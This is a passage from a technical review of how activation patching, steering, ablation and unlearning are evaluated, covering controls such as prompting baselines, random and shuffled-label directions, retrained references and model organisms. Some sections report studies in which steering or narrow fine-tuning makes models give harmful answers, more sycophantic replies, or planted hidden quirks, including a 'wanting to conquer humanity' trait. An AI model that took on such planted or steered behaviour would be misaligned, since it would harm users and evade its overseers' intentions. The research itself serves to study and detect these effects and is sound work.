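Yang and colleagues changed prompts, not activations, so applying their control to patching is an inference from their work. The same problem seems to arise in patching. A patch from "The key near the cabinet" into "The keys near the cabinet" inserts a value that the model computed from "key" instead of "keys", and those words differ in more than grammatical number.

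The researcher could make the same patch twice for each sentence, once from its singular twin and once from a control sentence that changes as many tokens but keeps the subject number. "The keys by the cabinet" would be useless as a control for a patch at "keys", because the changed word comes later and can't affect the activation there, so the patch would change nothing. "Our keys near the cabinet" avoids this problem by changing a word before "keys". "The locks near the cabinet" is a stricter control because it replaces the noun, as the singular twin does, but it is no longer a paraphrase.

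Suppose patching from the twin lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on average and patching from the "locks" sentence lowers it by 0.5 (invented numbers). Only the remaining 1.5 is evidence that the feature carries grammatical number. The biography result is a reason to use the signed change here, not just its size. Delisle and Tan's control is similar. It patches from a sentence in which only the distractor differs, but it checks for one particular confusion rather than general sensitivity to wording.

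Paraphrases could also show how close a match the researcher should demand. If the logit difference is −3.0 after "The key near the cabinet", −2.4 after "The key by the cabinet" and −3.5 after "The key beside the cabinet", then the reference is a range. An edited run with a logit difference of −2.6 matches it about as well as the counterfactual prompts match one another. With only the first prompt, the researcher might have recorded a shortfall of 0.4 and looked for a missing feature to explain it.

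### Removed concepts and biased models

Some edits have no counterfactual prompt because no text can leave out the concept they remove. A restaurant review can omit the service, so Abraham and colleagues could ask people to write the text that corresponds to removing it. Similarly, a patient can simply not have a headache, which is why Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on the symptom texts. But the subject of a sentence always has a number, so no text corresponds to an ablation meant to remove the number of "keys". A researcher could average the model's outputs for the singular and plural sentences and use that as the reference, but they would be deciding what "no number" ought to mean rather than observing how the model behaves without it.

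A close match also doesn't show that the model's response is good. In the restaurant data, changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.42. An edit that raised BERT's prediction by only 0.98 would match people's ratings but misrepresent how BERT responds to service. Similarly, an edit that changes the encoded gender in a Qwen3 model from male to female should lower the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. If it had no effect, it would fail as a test of how the model uses gender, even though the unchanged answer might be fairer to the person described. A claim that an edit removes the bias is a claim about control and needs a different reference, such as the model's answer when it is told to disregard gender.

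## Judging steering against prompting, random directions and side effects

Researchers can compare a patched run with the unedited run on a counterfactual prompt, but a steered run usually has no such reference. If a researcher adds a direction for formal language while a model explains how to boil an egg, no other input determines how formal the explanation should be. Researchers therefore judge steering by how strongly the intended trait appears in the text and by what gets worse. They also compare steering with simpler alternatives, such as asking the model to be formal.

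### Scoring the target and the damage

One score is the slope of the behaviour against steering strength. In an invented example, the logit difference between a formal and an informal greeting is 0 without steering, 1.5 at strength 1 and 3 at strength 2, so the slope is 1.5 per unit of strength. A slope can reveal small effects, but a change in logits may not change the model's answer. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B on 1,024 new test items and raised the score of the target answer relative to its rival by 0.37 on average, with no detectable change in how often the model chose it.

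The intervention success rate is the percentage of steered outputs in which the target appears, so 80 out of 100 texts gives a rate of 80%. But a model that wrote "Dear Sir" over and over would score 100% for formality, so the researcher also has to measure how much steering damages the text.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, put the target and the damage into one number. A judge model, whose ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another, gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

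overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. The unedited model scores close to zero because it rarely mentions the concept, even when its answers are good.

### Prompting as the rival

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features and tested whether Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B could work each concept into their answers to everyday instructions. They ran every steering method on ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength, and reported the score on the other five. For prompting, another language model wrote a short request to include the concept, and they put this request before the instruction.

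| Method, at layer 20 where it applies | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to produce the concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts that express the concept minus the average on texts that don't. Choosing among 14 strengths on only five instructions probably lowers the steering methods' scores, since it will sometimes select a poor strength. Prompting has no strength to choose, but this difference seems unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Prompting also improved far more than ReFT-r1 did between the smaller and the larger model, so it may become harder to beat as models get better at following instructions.

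### Why curves say more than one setting

A method's single score depends on how its steering strength was chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method P scores 1.5 for the concept and 1.0 for relevance at its chosen strength, while method Q scores 1.0 and 1.6. Neither is clearly better. But if P scores 1.0 and 1.8 at a lower strength, it matches Q on the concept and beats it on relevance. Only a curve of scores across strengths would show this.

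Wu and colleagues found that raising the steering strength always reduced relevance. As strength increased, the concept score mostly kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. A researcher who tried only one high strength in an early layer could conclude that the direction has little to do with the concept, even though a weaker edit would have produced the concept.

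Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used the curve to choose the steering strength with the largest effect on the target, provided that accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by no more than a fixed limit. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters up and down on seven behaviours, giving 56 cases, and then retested the chosen strengths on new questions.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that also passed on new questions |
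|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 edits still had their intended effect on new questions, so nearly all of the failures came from the accuracy requirement. Some of those failures may be due to noise. An edit passed only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its change in accuracy stayed above −1 point. Two of the three benchmarks had 1,500 new questions. With that many questions, if an edit changed 8% of the answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, its average effect would be zero, but the interval would still extend below −1 point. Raj accepts that the strictest limit is sensitive to this noise.

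The limits also protect only the abilities that the researcher measured. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not used in the selection, fell by 10 points on average. The mathematics test had 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 individual drops were clearly larger than chance would explain, so the average is more informative than any one case.

Experiments can vary how many tokens they steer as well as how strongly they steer them. Most studies steer every token the model generates, but Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the first one to five positions, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control and reduced general ability less. When a study finds steering too damaging, the reason may therefore be that it steered too many tokens.

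### Counting more side effects

AxBench measures damage only through relevance and fluency. SteerScope, the benchmark that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced in October 2026, has 15 measures. One scores the target and eleven score side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, social bias, and wrongly refused requests. The other three describe how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training data. For each side effect, the benchmark calculates

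degradation = (unedited score − steered score) / range of the scale

with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better, and then averages the eleven results.

The benchmark compared 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Some steering methods expressed the target more strongly than the better prompt, but all of those had greater average side effects, so the best choice depends on the purpose. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, raised the concept score on Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 out of a possible 2, with an average degradation of 12% of each scale.

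An average of eleven measures depends on their weights, so the researchers recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. The prompt remained unbeaten in over 99.8% of them on both models. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore have good reason to prefer a steering method. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

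Several weak edits increased accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge unrelated to the edits' targets. The gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the direction, so it came from something in the direction itself. Even a beneficial side effect can therefore be evidence that an edit changed more than its target.

Side effects that look modest on ordinary prompts can be much worse on others. The researchers built the edits from English examples and tested them on instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes from the unedited Gemma-2-2B on scales of 0 to 2, first for English and then for the average of the other four languages.

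| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

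HyperSteer uses a separate network to produce a direction from a written description of the target. In English, it expressed the concept about as well as the fixed prompt and reduced relevance only slightly more. In the other languages it expressed the concept just as strongly, but the loss of relevance more than doubled and the loss of fluency nearly tripled, which would not have shown up if only the concept had been measured.

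### The prompted model as a target to imitate

A prompted model can also supply a target for steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) have a model write a response under an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then run the same response through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the change that the prompt made to the activations at every token.

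In Llama-3.2-3B this change was large on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore train an edit whose strength depends on the activation itself:

h′ = h + α g(h) d, where g(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training adjusts w, b and the direction d so that the edited activations match the prompted ones. A-PSR, the version that edits every layer, scored 0.871 on the AxBench tasks for Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. A-PSR looks worse on SteerScope's wider set of measures, so whether it beats prompting depends on which side effects one counts.

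When the target is a prompted model, the evaluator has to choose which prompt the edit should imitate. Heyman and Vandeputte compared five instructions that all ask for sycophancy and found noticeably different effects on the activations. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, A-PSR was closer to its own prompt than these equivalent prompts were to one another. Requiring an even closer match would test whether the edit copies one particular wording. Relying on a single counterfactual prompt creates a similar problem, because an ordinary difference in wording can then look like a shortfall.

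Both prompts in the SteerScope table tell the model to bring in the concept even if it doesn't fit the question, so both make the answers less relevant. The fixed prompt reduces relevance nearly three times as much as the other. An edit that imitated either prompt perfectly would reduce relevance by the same amount as that prompt. A match with a prompted model can therefore show that the edit does what the prompt does, but not that it changes only the target.

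An edit can also produce the requested behaviour without matching the prompt's internal changes. Heyman and Vandeputte trained edits to make models follow formatting instructions. On Gemma-2-2B, single-layer edits trained to match the activations the prompt produces succeeded 39% of the time. Edits trained only to make the desired responses likely succeeded 55% of the time, and prompting 67%. For some instructions, matching the activations barely worked, probably because one direction per layer can't capture what the prompt does. A researcher who only wants to control the model's behaviour would choose the second kind of edit, but its success isn't evidence that it works the way the prompt does.

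### What losing to a prompt shows

A feature can be real and still steer a model less well than a prompt. A prompt can use everything the model has learned about following instructions, including where in an answer the concept would fit, while a feature supplies only one direction, and the researcher has to choose the layer, strength and timing. As with the edits that Bhalla and colleagues tested, doing worse than a prompt is evidence only against the feature's usefulness as a practical control.

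The feature's label may also be at fault. AxBench takes its concepts from automatically written labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract patterns. Wu and colleagues blame the poor results for sparse autoencoders at least partly on these labels. If the label is wrong, an edit may do what the feature does and still get a concept score of 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and brought their score close to LoRA's. LoRA scores well below prompting on AxBench, so the features still do too, but the original result clearly underrated them.

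Better detection doesn't guarantee better steering either. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature that best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. Detection improved considerably, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

A prompt can also be a weak baseline. Zhu and Zhu asked models to finish mathematics problems with the answer either in a box, which is common in mathematical text, or in plain text. Prompting worked well for the boxed answer, but steering was better at producing the plain one. They suggest that the models habitually box answers and that an instruction is less effective against a habit. If so, beating a prompt on such a task depends as much on the model's habits as on the quality of the direction.

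### Random directions and shuffled labels

Any large enough push on the activations will change the output, so the researcher needs to know how much of the effect depends on the particular direction. The usual control is to add a random direction of equal length. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English towards Chinese and measured the share of Chinese characters in its output. At layer 18 this share was 99.4% with the language direction and 2.7% with random ones. In the late layers of a smaller Llama model, random directions also caused some drift between languages, so part of the effect there was not specific to the language direction.

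Directions of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because a model may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted every direction until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They tested a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with a user's mistakes, computed as the average difference between activations on paired answers. It raised their score by 4.23, while random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, so about a quarter of the apparent success didn't depend on using information about the target. One possible reason is that almost any disturbance weakens a strong preference, such as the model's preference for agreeing with the user. Similarly, damage to a corrupted run can look like recovery in a patching study.

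A stricter control rebuilds the direction from the same pairs after swapping the two labels in about half of them, chosen at random. This removes the meaning of the labels but keeps the rest of the procedure. Luo and colleagues made 320 directions of each kind and compared them with the real one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Control direction | Had a larger effect than the real one | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
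|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of the activations | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The real direction failed the comparison with shuffled labels at the 1% significance level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But the four shuffled-label directions that beat it closely resembled it, with cosine similarities to it between 0.80 and 0.93.

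Shuffling might seem bound to destroy the original direction, since the swapped pairs largely cancel the others. The problem is that the researcher then scales the small remainder back up. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, u the real direction at unit length and n the number of pairs. After shuffling, the part of the average that lies along u typically has size rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The whole average has length of about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. The typical size of the cosine is the ratio of the two:

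A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

The √n cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. A was 0.61 in this layer. Luo and colleagues consider the failed test valid but narrower than it looks, and recommend reporting A and the cosines with any such control.

The same reasoning applies to averages. Raj found a mean effect of 0.124 for the real directions and close to zero for random directions, directions from shuffled labels, and directions matched for how much they disturb unrelated prompts. This is good evidence in the case of the random directions. But shuffled-label directions point against the target as often as towards it, so their mean could be near zero even if many of them steer strongly, and the spread of their effects is more informative.

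A direction can also beat random directions without being unique. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, control directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real direction had 73% of its effect on average. A researcher can reasonably conclude that the real direction matters, but many quite different directions would have passed the same test.

### Correcting the user or contradicting them

Even an effect that depends on the direction may not be the intended one. A direction that makes a model correct users' mistakes could be a direction for truth or for disagreement, and these can't be told apart using only prompts in which the user is wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who was mistaken and one with a user who was right. They scored the answers of Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite both by comparing complete answer choices and by comparing possible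 continuations.

Steering helped both models on both measures when the user was wrong. When the user was right, it made them less likely to give the correct answer in three of the four combinations of model and measure, as one would expect if steering had simply made them disagree with the user more. The exception was Qwen scored on answer choices, which did not get worse.

When people rated the models' free responses, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of stating the correct fact by 17 points when the user was wrong and did no harm when the user was right. Qwen hardly changed, even though the same directions had passed in Qwen and not in DeepSeek when the models were tested on answer choices.

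### Multiple-choice success that disappears in free text

Pres, Ruis and colleagues found similar reversals in 2024. They tested steering towards truthfulness and corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction from people, in conditions closer to ordinary use, and some of the edits were less effective than earlier reports had suggested. Multiple-choice tests remain common because they take little compute and need no judge. Raj still measured corrigibility only by multiple choice, but checked three other behaviours in free text.

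A steering direction can succeed on multiple-choice questions by favouring an answer's letter rather than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed directions from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then changed what the letters meant and applied the same directions. With the original meanings, steering raised the target answer's score relative to its rival by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random directions. When A meant "normal", B "expected" and C "taboo", steering still favoured the old letter by 3.07 and moved the choice between meanings 0.97 away from the target meaning.

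A component with 15% of the direction's squared length accounted for 96% of the preference for the old letters, but removing it did not make the edit follow the meanings any better. The letter effect almost vanished when the researchers computed the direction from activations before the answer options appeared. Directions for judging actions as bad, acceptable or good, however, mostly followed the meaning. Reassigning the letters takes little effort and shows whether a direction follows the letters or the meanings.

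Gao and colleagues also tested published directions on two Llama-2 models in both formats. The refusal direction had a large effect on choices between A and B but no detectable effect in free text. The sycophancy direction failed on the original multiple-choice questions but clearly made the free responses more sycophantic. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss an edit that works in free text, as well as pass one that doesn't.

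Raj found a similar split with different models. A judge model rated free responses from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unedited | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination raised the hallucination score just as much as steering towards it, which looks more like general disruption than control of hallucination. Testing the reversed direction takes at most one extra run, and without it, the last two columns would make steering towards hallucination appear to work. In 12 of the 288 sets of responses, at least one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and Raj left them out before judging, so the scores in the table don't include this side effect.

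## Fine-tuned and retrained models as the reference

A researcher can train a second model and use its behaviour as the reference for an intervention. This is useful when no counterfactual prompt shows what the model should do, as when an ablation removes grammatical number. A model trained without a concept could show what removing that concept should look like, and a model trained to have a behaviour could show what steering towards it should produce. A researcher can also train a known behaviour into a model, then check whether a method finds it or an edit changes it. All these comparisons assume that the training changed only the intended property, but it usually changes others too.

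### Training without the concept

The use of retraining as a check began with image classifiers. In the late 2010s, researchers tested explanation methods by blanking out the pixels a method rated as important and measuring how far accuracy fell. But a classifier may fail on a partly blanked photograph just because it has never seen one. Remove-and-retrain tests therefore also blank out the important pixels in the training images and train a new classifier on these altered images. If the new classifier also does badly, the missing pixels held information that the rest of the image doesn't supply. If it does well, it may be using pixels the original classifier ignored, so its accuracy is poor evidence of what the original relied on.

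CausaLM, which did worse than a simple baseline on the restaurant reviews, applies a similar idea to concepts in text. It continues training a language model, adjusting it so that a small classifier fails to predict the concept from the model's representation. The difference between the original and adjusted models' predictions estimates the concept's effect.

A retrained model is also the usual reference in machine unlearning, where researchers try to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model without training it again. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) examined what we can conclude when an unlearned image classifier matches a retrained one.

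They split a classifier into a representation φ(x), which is a list of numbers for each image x, and an output layer W that turns those numbers into scores. Suppose someone trains only the output layer, for one step, on an image x′. The score for any other image x then becomes

new score = old score − η g (φ(x′) · φ(x))

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the score for x′. The change at x depends on how similar the model's representations of x and x′ are. Two models can therefore give the same scores before the step and different scores after it.

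Suppose model A represents x as (1, 0) and x′ as (0, 1), with output weights (1, 1). Model B represents both images as (1, 0), with output weights (1, 0). Both models give both images a score of 1. After a step on x′ with ηg = 0.5, model A's score for x is still 1, but model B's falls to 0.5 because it represents the two images identically. Dolgova and colleagues prove that two models can stay in agreement after a step on each image in turn only if these similarities are the same in both models for every pair of images.

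### When retraining learns something new

One might expect a model retrained on less data to have the original model's features minus a few. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a small example in which this is false. Each input has a shortcut value s and two other values, z₁ and z₂, and the label y is either 1 or −1. The shortcut always has the same sign as the label. The product z₁z₂ also predicts the label, but in opposite directions for the examples to keep and the examples to delete. (Neither z₁ nor z₂ is informative alone, a pattern known as XOR.) If 10% of the data will be deleted, the values are:

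| Examples | Share of the data | Shortcut s | Product z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep | 90% | c × y | 0.1 × y |
| To delete | 10% | c × y | −0.9 × y |

Here c is a positive constant. Over the full data, the product's average relation to the label is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so a network trained on everything learns the shortcut and never develops a feature for the product. After the deletion, the product predicts every remaining label. The network computes the product from squared terms, whose weights grow faster the larger they already are. With enough training, the shortcut therefore becomes negligible compared with the product, although it still predicts every label.

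No edit that only removes something from the original network could match the retrained one. Removing the shortcut would leave the original with a score of zero for every input, while the retrained network would still get the right answers. A researcher who used the retrained network as the reference for an ablation would record a failure because the retrained network has a feature the original never had, not because the ablation left something behind.

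Unlearning methods that continue training the original network did not do much better. One of them gives the examples to be deleted random labels and trains on them. In this case, it leaves the shortcut 4.5 times as strong as the product feature, whereas under retraining that ratio approaches zero. Training the network to do worse on the deleted examples eventually reaches the right balance, but can take nearly as long as retraining.

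The exact cancellation is contrived, and the result describes the limit of very long training. But Dolgova and colleagues also found that ordinary image classifiers both lost and gained features when they deleted 20 of the 100 classes in a standard dataset and retrained. Some of the original features disappeared, and new ones appeared to about the same extent.

### Missing features in image classifiers

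To compare eight unlearning methods with retraining, Dolgova and colleagues measured how many of the retrained models' features each method lacked. A feature here is a pattern of responses across a set of images, taken from the main directions of variation in the representation. For each retrained feature, w is its strength, ρ is its best correlation with any feature of the unlearned models, and γ is the correlation that counts as a full match:

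d = √(1 − min(1, ρ/γ)²)

missing = √(Σ w²d²) / √(Σ w²)

Suppose that retraining produces two features with strengths 4 and 3, and that the unlearned models match the stronger one but have nothing like the weaker one. The score is then 3/5, or 0.6. Swapping the two groups of models instead measures the features that an unlearned model has and a retrained one would not.

They then kept each representation fixed, trained a new output layer on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and measured its accuracy.

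| Model | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original, with nothing removed | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

The random-label method lost almost 15 points of accuracy on a new task, although most of the eight methods do well on the usual tests of unlearning. The original model, with nothing removed, scored 89.7%, so a method that did nothing would also pass. Accuracy on a new task can therefore show that a method destroyed useful features, but not that it removed the intended ones.

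A relearning test can detect that failure. Dolgova and colleagues trained a new output layer on the kept images plus half of the deleted ones, then tested it on all the deleted ones. A model that still has features for the deleted classes should relearn them more easily than a retrained model. The results for the original model and for influence unlearning, which hardly changes it, formed a separate cluster. Among the other methods, those with a larger feature mismatch deviated further from the retrained model, relearning the deleted classes either better or worse than it did.

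### How far this applies to activation edits

Most of these methods change weights, but Dolgova and colleagues also edited representations. For a method called SalUn, adding the missing features from the retrained model recovered most of the lost accuracy on a flower task and a pet task, while adding random features did not. In the relearning test, removing the surplus features and adding the missing ones brought the model much closer to the retrained one. Removing the surplus features and adding random ones also helped, but less, so the choice of added features explains only part of the improvement.

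An ablation in a language model lasts for one run, and usually nobody trains the model afterwards, so the argument about one training step doesn't apply directly. The general problem remains, because a model with an edited activation can give the same answers as a retrained model on the test prompts and still differ from it in ways that matter on other prompts. A researcher could check for this by training new classifiers on the edited activations, as the relearning test does.

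Obtaining the retrained model is harder. Deleting all the pictures of one class is straightforward, but removing grammatical number from English text would leave text that is no longer English. Even for a concept that can be filtered out, such as a single person or event, the comparison may need several retrained models. The features a model learns can vary with its random starting point, so Dolgova and colleagues used groups of 20 models. Training that many large language models would be extremely expensive.

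Starting from a pretrained model takes less compute than training from scratch, but the model may still contain the concept. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took an image model pretrained on a large collection and trained it to sort pictures into ten classes. For the reference, they trained the same pretrained model on every class except birds. This reference model identified 0% of the bird pictures. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features for birds and moved the values of those features in the reference model towards their values in the ten-class model. The reference model then identified between 95.7% and 99.6% of the bird pictures, depending on the layer.

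Jang and colleagues conclude that the features for birds survived from pretraining. That is plausible, but the test itself supplies information about birds, because it takes values from a model that can recognise them and adds ten times the difference between the two models. High restoration may therefore show only that the later layers can still use such values, not that the retrained model computes them. In line with this, a method that resets layers of the model had a restored accuracy of 0% in every case. Whichever explanation is right, a model retrained from a checkpoint is not a clean example of a model without the concept.

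### Steering towards a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model is easier to obtain than a retrained one, and it can serve as a target for steering. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 prompts, averaged the difference between their activations at each chosen layer, and used this average to steer the original model towards the fine-tuned one. They then counted the answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated as both harmful and coherent. The table gives the results on one of their two benchmarks, at a steering strength of 3.

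| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The steering succeeded in all four models if the aim is to show that this direction can make a model harmful. Directions from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the harm does not come from fine-tuning on code in general. If the aim is to reproduce the fine-tuned model, only the result in the first row is close. The fine-tuned Llama model gave almost no harmful answers on this benchmark, but steering towards it produced harmful answers to a fifth of the requests.

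Even the close match in the first row is weak evidence, because the rate depends heavily on the steering strength. In separate tests on the same Qwen model, the rate was 0.3% at strength 1 and 37.4% at strength 2.5. At strength 5 it was 0%, but only because almost all the answers were incoherent. A researcher could probably find a strength between 1 and 2.5 that matched the fine-tuned model's 19.8%.

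Two models that answer harmful requests at the same rate can also differ in which requests they answer and what they say. Suppose that a fine-tuned model and a steered model each answer 20 of 100 harmful requests. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, they would overlap on only about four. Cao and colleagues don't report how often the two models agree on the same prompt, but they give examples in which the steered model answers a request that the fine-tuned model refuses. The fine-tuned Qwen model also often put unrelated code in its harmful answers, with an average score of 40 out of 100 for such material, compared with 11 for the steered model. Cao and colleagues reasonably consider the steered model's cleaner answers more dangerous, but the difference also means that steering did not reproduce what fine-tuning did.

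A stricter comparison would run the steered model and the fine-tuned model on each prompt and measure the distance between their output probabilities, as one can with a counterfactual prompt. It should also include a second fine-tuned model, trained on the same data in a different order. If the two fine-tuned models disagree on a tenth of the prompts, it would be unreasonable to expect the steered model to agree with either of them on more than nine-tenths.

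### The same edit in a model without the training

A second model can also serve as a negative control, showing what an edit does when its target is absent. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training, the model showed neither trait when asked ordinary questions. They then brought out one trait, by prompting or steering, and checked whether the other appeared with it.

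| Trait they brought out | Trait that appeared with it | With prompting | With steering, at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | 60% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% | 90% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 45% | 70% |

The steering results alone would be hard to interpret. The percentages are the highest from a search over layers and strengths, and with ten test questions per trait, 70% is probably seven answers. Strong steering in almost any direction might also make a model say odd things about friendship. The control addresses both concerns, because neither the prompts nor the steering produced the second trait in the ordinary Qwen model, which had not seen the documents.

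Hahm and colleagues tested whether the documents had merely made the two traits' directions similar, so that steering towards one also steered towards the other. They extracted a direction for the second trait and subtracted the part of the steering direction that lay along it. The second trait still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of the answers.

This kind of control is more informative than a random direction because it keeps the edit the same and changes the model's training history. It supports a claim about where an effect comes from, in this case the documents. It doesn't determine how large the effect should be, and it requires access to the model from before the training.

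### Planted behaviours

Researchers often test their methods on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. If steering or a probe fails to reveal the behaviour, they know it was there to find. But the training doesn't determine which activations produce the behaviour, unless the researcher also plants a specific pathway. A direction can therefore fail the test even though it works as its discoverer claimed.

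In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on how the organism was made. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all the rates were within 6 percentage points of a common reference model's rate.

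They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' activations on unrelated prompts. One method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy varied widely.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Average accuracy of the oracle |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk mixed into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
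| Learned from the answers of a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Learned from the answers of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learned from the answers of a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer from each pair it is shown. The models in the last three rows are "students", which learned their quirk from another organism's answers. Steering followed a similar pattern. To steer, Szablewski and colleagues added the average difference between the organism's activations and those of an earlier version of the model. They then had a language model guess the quirk from the resulting text. The guesses were usually worst for the students and for the models whose quirk was part of their original preference training.

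A benchmark that used only the most common kinds of organism would therefore have made these methods look better than one that included students. The training methods also ranked differently from quirk to quirk and between the two base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only for the cake quirk. That quirk was hard to detect however they trained the model, so the scores had less room to vary. They recommend testing a method on organisms made in several ways, including students, and reporting how often each organism shows its behaviour.

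### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

Most organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data almost entirely about the planted behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 33 organisms and their original models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Steering an organism with this difference made it write text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained to love cats, when steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

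The researchers gave these results to a language-model agent and asked it what each organism's training had been about. The agent got at least the general subject right for 91% of the organisms. An agent that didn't have the results but could send the models up to 50 prompts got it right for 39%.

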